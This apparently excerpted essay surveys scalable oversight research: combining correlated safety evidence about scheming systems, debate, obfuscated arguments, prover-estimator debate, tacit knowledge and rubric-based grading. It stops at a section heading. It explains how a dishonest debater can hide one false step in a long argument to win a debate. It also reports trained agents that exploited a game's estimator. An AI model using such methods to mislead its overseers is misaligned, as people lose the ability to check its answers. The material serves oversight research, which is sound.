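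Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that before reading the papers, we think there is a 50% chance that the system is scheming and a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. A system that isn't scheming always gives reassuring results. If the theory is right, a scheming system gives a reassuring result in half of all studies, independently each time. If it is wrong, the studies can't detect scheming, so a scheming system gives a reassuring result every time.

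For one paper, the chance that a scheming system would look safe is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 55%

A judge who reads a single paper and reports 55% has made no mistake, and has even allowed for doubt about the theory. The mistake comes when someone multiplies ten of these figures together. That gives a scheming system a 0.55<sup>10</sup>, or 0.25%, chance of looking safe in all ten papers, and the estimated probability of scheming falls from 50% to about 0.25%. The correct calculation counts the doubt about the theory only once:

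0.9 × 0.5<sup>10</sup> + 0.1 × 1 = 10.1%

The probability of scheming is then 0.101/(1 + 0.101), or about 9.2%, which is 36 times as high.

| Reassuring papers | Probability of scheming if we treat the papers as independent | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 14% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

With three papers, the error is small enough to overlook. As the number of papers grows, the wrong method makes us more and more confident, but the true risk stops falling at about 9.1%. An eleventh paper of the same kind would barely lower it. A study that tested the theory itself, and reduced our doubt about it from 10% to 1%, would lower the risk to about 1.1%. Someone has to see what the ten papers have in common to know that this is the study to ask for.

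According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing scalable oversight methods do not handle combining answers well. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step holds. A safety assessment, however, has to combine probabilities, and the right way to do so depends on how the pieces of evidence are related.

### Can people find the connections by splitting the work?

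We could also split up this problem by asking different people to check pairs of papers for shared assumptions. Ten papers make only 45 pairs, and these checks would catch two papers that use the same technique. But they could miss dependence among three or more papers, because a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are.

For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records three facts: whether the first landed heads, whether the second did, and whether they matched. No single fact helps predict another, but any two determine the third. A person who checked only pairs would conclude that the three facts were independent. To rule out every such pattern among ten papers, people would have to check all 1,013 groups of two or more.

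Errors shared by AI agents or human reviewers can also connect papers from the outside. Some connections matter only once circumstances change. For example, several papers might assume that the next system can't interfere with its own training, and they would all fail at once if it learned to do so.

An AI agent could pick out a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to understand. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that we would then have to trust the agent's judgment about which papers matter most. Safety engineers have also proposed Bayesian belief networks, which map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. The map makes the assumptions visible and the arithmetic routine. Whoever draws it still has to know about the connections, and leaving one out does the same damage as leaving a question out of a tree.

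### How could researchers find out?

Bowkis and colleagues propose several experiments on problems whose answers researchers already know. Some would use tasks that experts can judge easily but laypeople can't. Others would use finished research projects that are too recent to appear in an AI model's training data.

To test recombination most directly, researchers could give laypeople tasks whose evidence is connected in complicated ways, then compare how well new and existing oversight methods help them. A simpler test would be to ask AI agents to predict sets of related events and check whether they account for the connections. Researchers could also vary how teams of people and AI agents divide and review their work, and measure which arrangements reproduce the known results. In an adversarial version, one team would use an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team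 would try to catch them with AI help.

Another proposal would avoid much of the recombining. An AI agent would condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check thoroughly. To score the new studies, a second agent would read only them and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. This would show whether the new studies were faithful to the original research, but if ten original papers shared a false assumption, new studies faithful to them would probably contain that assumption too.

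## Can an argument be false when nobody can find the false step?

Debate needs so few human verdicts because an opponent is supposed to find the bad step and show it to the judge. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often prevent this with an obfuscated argument. Such an argument is long and contains a fatal error that neither debater can efficiently locate, although both know the conclusion is false.

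### Physics debates between people

The problem came to light in debates that OpenAI ran from 2019, with people in place of AI systems. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the rules in *Writeup*. Two people who understood physics well debated a question, one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a wrong one. A judge then had up to ten minutes to read the debate and choose between them. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but confuse most people. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

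The researchers wanted careful judges who were not experts, so they accepted people who answered all five questions in a reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. They aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

Early debates, in which the two sides exchanged short messages, fell short of this even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed the subject. The researchers therefore made debaters support each claim with two to four subclaims and spend the next round on one that they disputed, so that the judge had to decide only the last round. Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording. For example, one used "the iceberg" to mean first the ice and the air inside it, and later the ice alone. The researchers then added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of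 the opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which meaning would be convenient.

These changes helped with evasion and ambiguity, but not with arguments that were too big for either debater to check. Under the rules, an argument stood unless the opponent could point to a flaw. A dishonest debater could therefore make a large argument with a small mistake somewhere in it, and the honest debater could only guess where it was.

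There is only informal evidence that debaters can write a false argument whose false step nobody can find. On the AXRP podcast, Barnes said that the team had not robustly shown this by experiment. They had written a number of such arguments, looked them over and concluded that someone who practised could become good at writing them.

### One false step among a thousand

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, which are extremely hard to find. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so she only has to rule out factors in that range. She splits the range in two and claims that neither half contains a factor.

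Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without knowing roughly where the factor is. Whichever half he picks, Alice splits it again. After about a thousand rounds they reach a single number, and the judge checks whether it divides RSA-2048. It almost certainly doesn't, so Alice wins, even though the check was easy and the judge made no mistake. The prime-counting game looks very similar, but there Bob always knew which claim to challenge because he could count the primes himself.

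Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work in practice, because judges could learn to distrust arguments that depend on finding factors. But they also give a method for more ordinary claims. The dishonest debater picks a relevant subclaim that could easily be true or false, then argues that it is true and that it supports the conclusion.

Suppose a bus line will not cover its costs, and both debaters are sure of this because every similar line has lost money. Alice says that it will, for two reasons:

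1. Most passengers will pay the full fare.
2. If most passengers pay the full fare, the line will cover its costs.

Neither debater knows how many passengers will pay the full fare. If most of them do, reason 2 is false. If most of them don't, reason 1 is false and reason 2 counts as true, because in formal logic an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Exactly one reason is therefore false, and Bob might as well toss a coin. If he attacks reason 1, Alice brings in another uncertain claim, such as that most passengers will travel at peak times:

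- 1.1. If most passengers travel at peak times, most will pay the full fare.
- 1.2. If statement 1.1 is true, most passengers will pay the full fare.

If reason 1 is true, so are both of these. If it is false, exactly one of them is false. Which one depends on when people travel, and Bob doesn't know that either. Alice can defend reason 2 in the same way. Each new level doubles the number of leaves, but only one leaf in the whole tree is ever false.

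After ten levels there are 1,024 leaves. If Bob has to guess at every level, he reaches the false one in one debate out of 1,024. A judge who never makes a mistake will therefore rule in Alice's favour 99.9% of the time. Better judges can't help, because the judge never sees the false step in the debates Alice wins.

Judging every leaf would expose the error, but would take 1,024 verdicts instead of one, and over a billion if the tree had 30 levels. Barnes says iterated amplification has an equivalent problem. A split can include questions that the model doesn't know how to answer, and people can't always tell such a split from a good one without unpacking the entire tree.

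### Why not reject every argument like this?

If a judge rejected every long argument that the opponent, Bob, insisted had an error somewhere, a dishonest Bob could defeat a sound argument by making the same claim that an honest Bob makes about an obfuscated one.

A sound argument and an obfuscated one look almost the same to the judge, because nearly every step in the obfuscated argument is right. If one step in 1,024 is wrong, a judge who checks 100 at random has a 90% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the judge would have to check about 973 steps, so the debate would save almost no work.

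The honest side's physics arguments also depended on many steps. Two of them already had around 30 steps each when less than half of the argument was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater at a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

An honest debater may sometimes be able to explain the difference. In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could argue that the proof behind the quick test is short, so anyone who suspected a mistake in it should be able to find it. In physics the reasons are harder to put into words. Barnes said on AXRP that an argument about forces might look fishy to her because arguments about energy are generally simpler. A judge who knows no physics can't tell whether that is a good reason for suspicion.

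Arguments with flaws that nobody can find seriously limit what debate can do. The 2018 PSPACE result assumes perfect debaters, who can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They believed that neither kind of argument exists for many important decisions.

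### Letting the opponent be unsure

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores one way to expose a debater who claims to know more than she does. Bob multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some range. If she says no and he knows that it does, he has caught her. But Bob must make up problems that look just like the real ones and whose answers he knows, which is too hard for some kinds of problem. Alice might also reply that she doesn't know.

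In June 2025 Brown-Cohen and Irving presented *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a method they had developed with Georgios Piliouras. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice is the prover, Bob is the estimator, and each round has four steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which can depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
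3. Alice chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim for the next round.

In each round, the judge checks whether Bob's new probabilities fit the one he gave earlier for the claim they support. If they don't, and his earlier figure was wrong in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points. If her prediction fails, she loses the same number. If she had said his figure was right, she neither gains nor loses. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true. Bob's score is always the opposite of Alice's, and the number of points at stake more than doubles each round.

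In the bus example, Bob gives Alice's conclusion a probability of 0%. He gives reason 1 a probability of 50%, and says that if reason 1 is true, reason 2 has a probability of 0%. The chance that both are true is then 50% × 0% = 0%, which matches the probability he gave the conclusion. Alice's trick had worked because nobody, including her, knew where the flaw was. She can now challenge the 50%, but she doesn't know how many passengers will pay the full fare either. Her guess about whether 50% is too high or too low will be right half the time, so on average she gains nothing.

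Now suppose Alice's conclusion is true and a dishonest Bob gives it 10%. If he gives accurate probabilities for the subclaims, they won't fit the 10%, and Alice wins that round. If he makes them fit, at least one of them must be too low, and Alice can pursue it. Bob can avoid being caught until the last round, but then the judge's verdict exposes him. Because the stakes keep rising, this late win is worth more than all of Alice's earlier losses combined. If the stakes triple each round, losses of 1, 3 and 9 points add up to 13, and the next win is worth 27.

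Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove two things about the game:

- An honest Alice can guarantee herself a minimum reward whatever Bob does, as long as she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, a condition explained below.
- Whatever dishonest strategy Alice adopts, Bob has a reply that keeps her expected reward close to zero when she lies, and it needs computing power comparable to hers.

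Alice therefore does best by telling the truth. The guarantee against lying holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The proof shows only that Bob's reply exists. It constructs that reply using the true answers, so in practice training would have to find the reply another way.

### Stable and unstable arguments

An argument is stable if small errors about its subclaims lead to an even smaller error about its conclusion. Suppose that the probability of each subclaim changes by less than *ε*. The argument is stable if, for some number *ρ* below 1,

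change in the probability of the conclusion < *ρ* × *ε*

This is a stricter relative of the condition for doubly-efficient debate, in which the corresponding number, *K*, could be greater than 1.

As an example of a stable argument, suppose the council will accept an income forecast if at least two of three independent sources support it: a survey, ticket sales on a similar route and a count of people at bus stops. All three do, but Bob gives each only a 90% chance of supporting it. This implies a 97.2% chance that at least two do, so his error of 10 percentage points on each source leads to an error of only 2.8 points on whether the forecast meets the council's test.

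The argument becomes unstable if the forecast is right only when the number of trips, the average fare and the number of working days are all right. If Bob gives each of these a 90% chance of being right, the forecast has a 72.9% chance, so errors of 10 points grow to 27.

A dishonest Bob can exploit this growth in a long chain of steps. He can rate each step of a sound 1,000-step argument at 99.9% and its conclusion at only 37%. These ratings are consistent with each other, and each step's rating is off by at most 0.1 percentage points, so Alice gains almost nothing by challenging the step ratings. Without stability, lying still isn't rewarded, but telling the truth may not be either. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore say that usefulness depends on stability but safety does not.

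They also show how to make an argument stable. A majority of the evidence can decide each claim that people judge directly, if there is enough independent evidence for it, much as in von Neumann's method for building reliable machines. But we can't tell from the judge's answers whether the evidence is independent. If three sources copied their figures from the same survey, they provide no more evidence than one, yet a judge who approves all three gives the same answers as if they were independent. Someone has to know where the figures came from, as with the ten safety papers that shared an assumption.

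Irving also pointed out that mathematicians can rewrite a problem so that it has plenty of independent evidence, but much of that evidence may consist of questions Alice can't answer, in which case the resulting stability doesn't help her.

### Does this solve the problem?

Barnes replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that she was impressed by the technical work, but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition. She noted that stability rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct.

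Jacob Pfau, a colleague of Irving's, asked Barnes to explain. He thought many people would be surprised that obfuscation threatened the usefulness of debate but not its safety. Barnes answered that she had always seen it this way, since a judge can stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was doing that without also ignoring sound arguments, and she didn't think the new method solved the examples from 2020.

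She saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice. Her recipe for building them might fail for many claims, or most of what debaters know might have a short and stable argument. The honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Second, there might be a way to tell whether the debaters would recognise a flaw if there were one. Judges could then trust some long, unstable arguments, such as a proof in which the debaters can quickly tell whether each lemma is right.

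Irving agreed with her. He thought experiments since the original debate paper had been too weak to detect the problem. He hoped for more debates between people and for collections of questions designed to reveal it. Pfau suggested asking whether a textbook uses a particular theorem to prove another, with only the debaters able to see the proof. The debaters would have to argue about which proof is most natural, and he wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who get the right answer very reliably, not just slightly more often than without debate.

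Other readers raised two more problems. If Alice is a stronger model than Bob, she may know where the flaw is and avoid it, so the method needs Bob to know what Alice knows. And if all judges share a bias, Alice can write subclaims that exploit it. Irving called this a big issue that needs separate work.

### How far could a better method go?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method for the same class of problems. After Alice splits a claim into subclaims, she loses if Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random for the next round, with probabilities set by a formula. He never has to work out which subclaims are false.

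Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if a majority of 99 published papers support it, and Alice claims that 66 do. If the assumption isn't justified, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error. But if Alice claims only 50 papers, a single error can overturn her conclusion, and Bob may have just a 1 in 50 chance of finding it.

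Let *s* measure how sensitive each split is, so that *s* is 4 for the majority of 66 papers and 50 for the majority of 50. After *d* rounds,

chance that Bob exposes a false claim ≥ 1/*s*<sup>*d*</sup>

With five rounds and *s* equal to 4, the chance is at least 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 repetitions would expose a false claim 95% of the time. That is far fewer than the roughly 9.5 billion leaves in the full tree. But if an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right, *s* is 1,000, and picking at random has little advantage over checking everything.

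The guarantee covers each individual question, and the honest strategy works whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better on a given tree if the only way to learn which leaves are false is to ask for human judgments or predict them. This supports Barnes's view, because new debate rules alone won't solve the problem for long arguments that depend on every step. Debaters would also need a more stable argument or further knowledge of how human judgments are related.

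Methods without an opponent can also need this condition. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) have a single AI prove its answer to a person who checks only a few of the human judgments behind it. For most of their methods, the answer must stay the same even if a small share of those judgments change. They consider this natural because people make mistakes, so a result that depends on every judgment doesn't mean much. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) relies on a similar condition. Its experiment used 50 images chosen because they met the condition, so it can't show how often real tasks would meet it.

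Training may also fail to produce the behaviour the theory predicts. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested prover-estimator games with AI agents that learned by trial and error. The agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no useful information, rather than becoming honest. Ordinary debate has done better with AI judges, as in Kenton and colleagues' work on mathematics problems, but those problems had known answers. No one seems to have repeated the physics debates with the new rules and human judges.

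## Which judgments resist being broken into steps?

Every method described so far requires someone to find easy steps that together give the answer, so each relies on Assumption 1, that hard tasks have such steps. The best-known counterexamples are tasks people do in a second but can't explain, such as recognising a friend's face.

### Knowing more than we can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that a person can use but can't state as explicit steps. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with people who can ride a bicycle but don't know how they keep their balance, or are quite wrong about it.

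One of Polanyi's examples is an attempt to break a face into parts. British police had a file of 550 facial features, such as eyes, lips and chins. A witness picked the closest match for each feature, and the police combined the choices into a picture. According to Polanyi, this picture was only one clue among others. Even a photograph may not be enough to identify someone. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over pictures of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only in a film of him walking.

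Polanyi also thought that attending to the parts can destroy the skill. If you repeat the word "table" twenty times while concentrating on your lips and tongue, it stops meaning anything. A facial feature also looks different in isolation. This is a problem for local judgment because people may misread a part they would have understood within the whole. Polanyi accepted that taking something apart can deepen our understanding of it if we then put it back together, but a person who sees only one step can't put the whole back together.

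Arguments about tacit knowledge often run together three claims:

1. People can't state how they make a judgment.
2. No explicit procedure could make the judgment as well as they do.
3. A procedure exists, but it is too long for people to use.

Malik (2021), in *Tacit Knowing*, similarly distinguishes weak from strong tacit knowing. In the weak kind, the person can't state the rule but an observer could, as when a physicist works out the laws that a cyclist obeys. In the strong kind, nobody could ever put the knowledge into words. Malik counts Polanyi among those who believe in the strong kind.

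Yet one of Polanyi's own examples involves a rule so simple that the experimenters could have written it on a card. They showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People began to expect the shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which syllables preceded it.

Assumption 1 can still hold in cases like this, because a decomposition doesn't have to copy the way an expert thinks. The assumption fails if no procedure is good enough. If the only good procedure is far too long, it is true in theory but useless to an overseer.

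According to ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that nobody could describe expert skill and build it into a machine, and that machine learning could not produce it either. Machine learning has since produced systems that translate and recognise faces very well. Each system is an explicit procedure made of ordinary arithmetic, although nobody can read it as a set of instructions. The serious difficulty in breaking these skills into steps is the length of the procedure.

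### Translating a sentence that nobody reads

Christiano's plan shows overseers only very short inputs to protect them from manipulation, and Dai used translation to challenge it. A good translator has learned from a great many examples and may be able to use that knowledge only by reading a sentence and translating it. If no one in a group of translators is allowed to read a whole sentence, the group can't use most of what its members know.

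Christiano replied by sketching how the group could translate a text. It would first work out what the text means and then express that meaning in the other language. Someone who sees only a label for a sentence considers every way to split that sentence in two. For each split, helpers list the plausible meanings of each half, and others judge which pairs of meanings fit together. The helpers split the halves in the same way. They can also ask whether a phrase is an idiom, or look up how other writers have used it.

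Dai asked Christiano to break into small steps the task of interpreting a subtly ambiguous 20-word sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. Christiano sketched the top of the tree of subtasks and reached one reading. He thought that finding the other would take a much deeper tree, and perhaps a search through a very large collection of text.

The full tree is enormous. If helpers start afresh every time a phrase comes up, the number of questions about the meanings of phrases in a sentence of *n* words is

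3<sup>*n* − 1</sup>

If helpers interpret a 20-word sentence by trying every way to split it in two, then do the same for each part, they must complete about 1.2 billion tasks. The number falls to 210 if they record the possible meanings of each phrase and reuse them, because a 20-word sentence contains only 210 runs of consecutive words. But somebody still has to choose among the recorded meanings, and the right choice often depends on the rest of the text.

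The method also replaces a translator's feel for language with explicit linguistics. If linguists are wrong about some construction, every helper will repeat the error, and asking more helpers won't remove it. Saunders agreed, but suggested that the group could learn from customers who send back bad translations. It could start from the wrong word and trace the error down the tree. Dai doubted this would work. When programmers debug translation software, they use their own sense of the language to see which intermediate result looks wrong, and people who see only fragments can't do that.

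Dai also argued that a task might be harder to learn through explicit steps than directly. By 2018, AI systems had learned to translate by training on pairs of sentences, but as far as he knew, none had learned to apply linguistics well enough to reproduce that ability. Christiano accepted that this difficulty is a general restriction on iterated amplification.

Dai saw no way to match the best translation software except by having people carry out its calculations by hand, as "human transistors". A network with a billion adjustable numbers needs about two billion additions and multiplications for each word or part of a word it produces. At ten seconds per operation, one person working full-time would need about 2,800 years to produce a single word.

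Having people do a translation network's arithmetic by hand would not help an overseer, even with unlimited time. Every step is easy, so the task meets assumption 1 as stated, but the people doing the sums don't use what they know about language or what the customer wants. If the network has learned to mistranslate, perfect arithmetic will reproduce the mistranslation. Steps are useful for oversight only if a person's judgment on them provides some evidence about whether the answer is good.

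### The impoverished overseer

Christiano proposed breaking tasks down anyway, even if after enough rounds the system had no knowledge of French and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. He described this as replacing the original overseer with an "impoverished" one, who can answer only the billion most common questions.

He then asked whether the impoverished overseer is still universal. An overseer is universal if enough copies, working together for long enough, can become arbitrarily good at reasoning. Otherwise, the group gets stuck at some level however large it grows. A universal group doesn't have to know everything an expert knows. It could start without knowing French, for example, and learn it from books or French speakers.

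Christiano needs a procedure that makes a group of people reason well, and someone must still find one even if the group can carry out any computation. He argued that if people are universal at all, some set of questions must be enough to support all further reasoning. At worst, that set would contain every question a person could ask in a lifetime. Finding a small enough set seemed to him to require a better understanding of intelligence.

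Consulting experts could restore some of the lost abilities, but would bring back the need for trust. If the group asks a French translator to translate a whole sentence, it relies on a judgment it can't check. Dai pointed out that the original dilemma also returns, because long messages might manipulate the expert, while short ones would not let the expert use everything they know.

He was more worried about common sense than about French. People often fail to notice that a sentence is ambiguous, and he expected an impoverished overseer to take requests too literally. Suppose someone in the group reads only "Is the bus free on Sundays?" A bus company might be asking whether a vehicle is available, while a passenger would be asking about the fare. Anyone who saw the original request would know which question to answer, probably without noticing the ambiguity.

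### Can a picture be judged one pixel at a time?

Christiano based his hopes for recognising pictures on the image debate, in which two debaters argue about a picture the judge can't see. One debater says it shows a cat because the ears are pointed. If the other disagrees, the first makes a simpler claim, such as that two lines meet at an angle of 60 degrees at the edge of the left ear. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge then looks at.

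Irving and colleagues tested a simpler version with computer programs in all three roles and a handwritten digit as the picture. One debater had to argue for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Each named its digit, and then they took turns revealing pixels, up to six in total. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from six random pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% on random pixels, but when the debaters chose the pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% on random pixels to 85.2% in debate.

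The dishonest debater's successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. One likely reason is that the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the writing, so an honest debater could not rule out an 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

This judge assessed all six pixels together, using what it had learned about the shapes of digits, rather than judging each pixel separately. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can do well with a small part of a picture, but not that recognising a digit can be reduced to separate verdicts on pixels.

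A newer paper, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, tested how much the opponent contributed. A small neural network judged a picture from 4 of its 36 blocks. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single agent picks an answer and shows the blocks that best support it, and measured how often the agent's chosen answer was right.

The researchers first used judges trained only on random blocks. On all six sets of pictures, the single agent (consultancy) became less accurate as it searched harder for persuasive blocks, by between 3 and 23 percentage points. Debate prevented most of this decline, but it was never more than 3 points better than averaging the judge's guesses over every possible choice of four blocks. When the researchers instead trained judges on the way the agents chose blocks, debate did not do meaningfully better than consultancy.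 Having an opponent seems mainly to have protected judges that hadn't learned to allow for biased evidence.

Averaging worked because random blocks of a picture usually point towards the right answer. The researchers note that this would not hold for random lines of a book.

They also had a network look at the whole picture and give an answer, and a program then chose the blocks that would best persuade the judge of that answer. With these blocks, the judge was right 99.2% of the time on handwritten digits, as often as the network. Four blocks can therefore be enough, but something that has seen the whole picture may have to choose them.

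People have also played the game with photographs of cats and dogs. The debaters can talk, draw rectangles and reveal one pixel each. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains a cat's green eye, and Bob replies that it is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would continue above or below the rectangle, and Bob has to invent another lie to explain why it doesn't. In Irving and colleagues' informal games, the honest player usually won.

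One person who played several times found single pixels much less useful than expected. A pixel can't show whether an animal has whiskers, because a pale dot could also be fur or reflected light. Pupil shape was almost the only feature that a pixel could reliably settle. Otherwise, the players could agree about every pixel and still disagree about whether, say, a dark spot was a nose or fur. The judge also had to know about cats and dogs. This player once argued that an animal was a cat because it had a tortoiseshell coat, which dogs can't have, and realised that a judge who didn't know this might just as easily believe an invented fact.

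Dai thought the game would work only for categories whose differences the judge can explicitly understand. People can tell two similar-looking people apart without being able to say how. A debater might be able to measure some difference, such as the distance between the eyes, but would then have to convince the judge that it identifies the person. The judge's ability to recognise faces would not help, because the judge never sees the face.

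### What happened when crowds did the work in pieces?

Since the 2000s, online marketplaces have let people hire strangers for jobs that take a few minutes. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) notes that about 30% of what these workers produce is low quality, and that small changes in the instructions affect their work. Researchers therefore designed workflows, which split a large task into small jobs and specify how to combine the results.

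In one system, Turkomatic, workers had to split up complex tasks as well as do them. According to 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, unsupervised workers had trouble planning. Planning succeeded on a range of tasks when more knowledgeable workers took part and the person who requested the work could review and edit it along the way. This gives some support to decomposition, but it also suggests that somebody who understands the whole task should oversee the plan.

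Stories are especially hard to write in pieces, because a change to one scene can spoil another. In *Mechanical Novel*, Kim, Sterman and colleagues (2016) had crowds write short stories by alternating between choosing a goal for improving the story, after reflecting on it, and splitting that goal into small revisions. The stories were better than those from a workflow in which workers simply kept improving the text. Small jobs can evidently contribute to a coherent story if people regularly consider it as a whole.

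In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine (2017) studied 22 workers in six online teams, each building a website according to a workflow. The workflows helped people coordinate, but often stopped them from changing the plan when they discovered a problem. Since complex work generally requires such changes, they suggest that fixed workflows may never be enough for it, however much they are improved. Some of the same researchers had more success with temporary organisations of online experts, which could rearrange themselves during the work and completed projects in product design, software development and game production.

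These workers were all producing things, which may be harder to divide into steps than judging them. The decomposition methods are also less rigid than a fixed workflow. In iterated amplification, for example, a person can read one answer before choosing the next subquestion. But a helper who discovers that the original question was a mistake can only say so in an answer, and people higher in the tree may not act on it.

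### When scoring the parts works better

A person who sees the whole can also be wrong. Polanyi describes a room with slanting walls, in which a boy in one corner looks taller than a man in another. Knowing that this is an illusion usually doesn't make it go away. But if you keep tapping the wall with a stick, you eventually see the room's true shape. Here, many small checks correct an overall impression that almost everyone shares.

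Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of making predictions about people, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. Experts made an overall judgment, while fixed rules gave points for separate factors. In about 20 studies, the rules almost always did at least as well as the experts.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those made by rules, mostly in medicine and psychology. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts in only 6% to 16%. The rules were still more accurate when the experts had more experience.

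The case most like a task broken into steps comes from Einhorn (1972), *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination*. Pathologists examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. They rated several features of each sample and the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical formula that combined the same doctors' ratings of the features did. The doctors had seen useful things in the samples but could not combine them well.

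This is good evidence that splitting up a judgment can improve it, even when experts can't explain how they reach their overall view. But rating even one feature of a tissue sample takes years of training and probably a good deal of tacit knowledge. The decomposition removed the need to trust the pathologists' overall judgment, but pathologists still had to rate the features.

The formula also needed records of how long patients had lived, which an overseer often lacks. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found that rules often beat experts even when they weight every factor equally. People then need to know only which factors matter and whether each one makes the outcome more or less likely, but that is still a lot to know about a new kind of AI system.

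Rules can miss unusual facts too. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week because he goes every week, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about his leg will make a better prediction than the formula. Similarly, no score for the survey or the operator's quotation would reveal the free bus passes.

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, offer a way to decide when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, and Klein had studied skilled people such as fire commanders. They agreed on two conditions:

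- The situation must contain regular clues to what will happen.
- The expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those clues.

Experienced firefighters and nurses can meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts generally don't. Experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

Recognising faces and translating everyday sentences also meet both conditions, so splitting these tasks into steps may lose good judgment, though we can often check the results. Estimating whether the next AI system has a hidden goal is different, because nobody has made many such estimates and learned which were right. An expert's overall impression deserves less trust there, so we risk losing less by splitting the question up. The same lack of feedback makes it hard to know whether the separate scores, or the rule that combines them, are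 any good.

### Checklists for AI outputs

Developers grading AI systems can ask for one overall score or use a rubric, which lists separate criteria. The simplest rubrics are checklists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a summary mentions the main finding.

In *TICKing All the Boxes*, Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2024) had an AI model write a checklist for each task and then answer the questions on it. Its judgments exactly matched human preferences 52.2% of the time, compared with 46.4% when it gave each output an overall score directly. Checklists also raised agreement between people scoring AI responses from 0.194 to 0.256, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both figures are low, so most of the disagreement remained even with a checklist.

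The benefit is less consistent in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025). Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues tested six ways of generating checklists with AI judges of eight sizes. Using checklists only for some questions tended to help when the judges compared two outputs, but the results were mixed when they scored one output at a time.

These studies measure success mainly by agreement with people's overall judgments, so they can't easily show that a checklist is more accurate than those judgments. Furuhashi and colleagues found that some checklist questions had little relation to the scores people gave, yet often matched criteria people had written themselves. People may therefore say that something matters but fail to consider it when giving an overall score. If so, some of the disagreement between checklists and people comes from errors in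 the overall scores. Similarly, the pathologists' ratings of separate features contained information that their overall ratings did not.

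## What do long mathematical proofs show about checking step by step?

Unlike recognising a face, checking a mathematical proof can be divided into steps. Each step is supposed to follow from earlier ones, and a trained reader can check one without having an opinion about the rest. Irving and colleagues used the example of a proof thousands of pages long to show how little a debate judge would need to know. If people can check anything reliably in small steps, they should be able to check a proof, and mathematicians have been doing this long enough to leave a record of the results.

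### A proof of 15,000 pages

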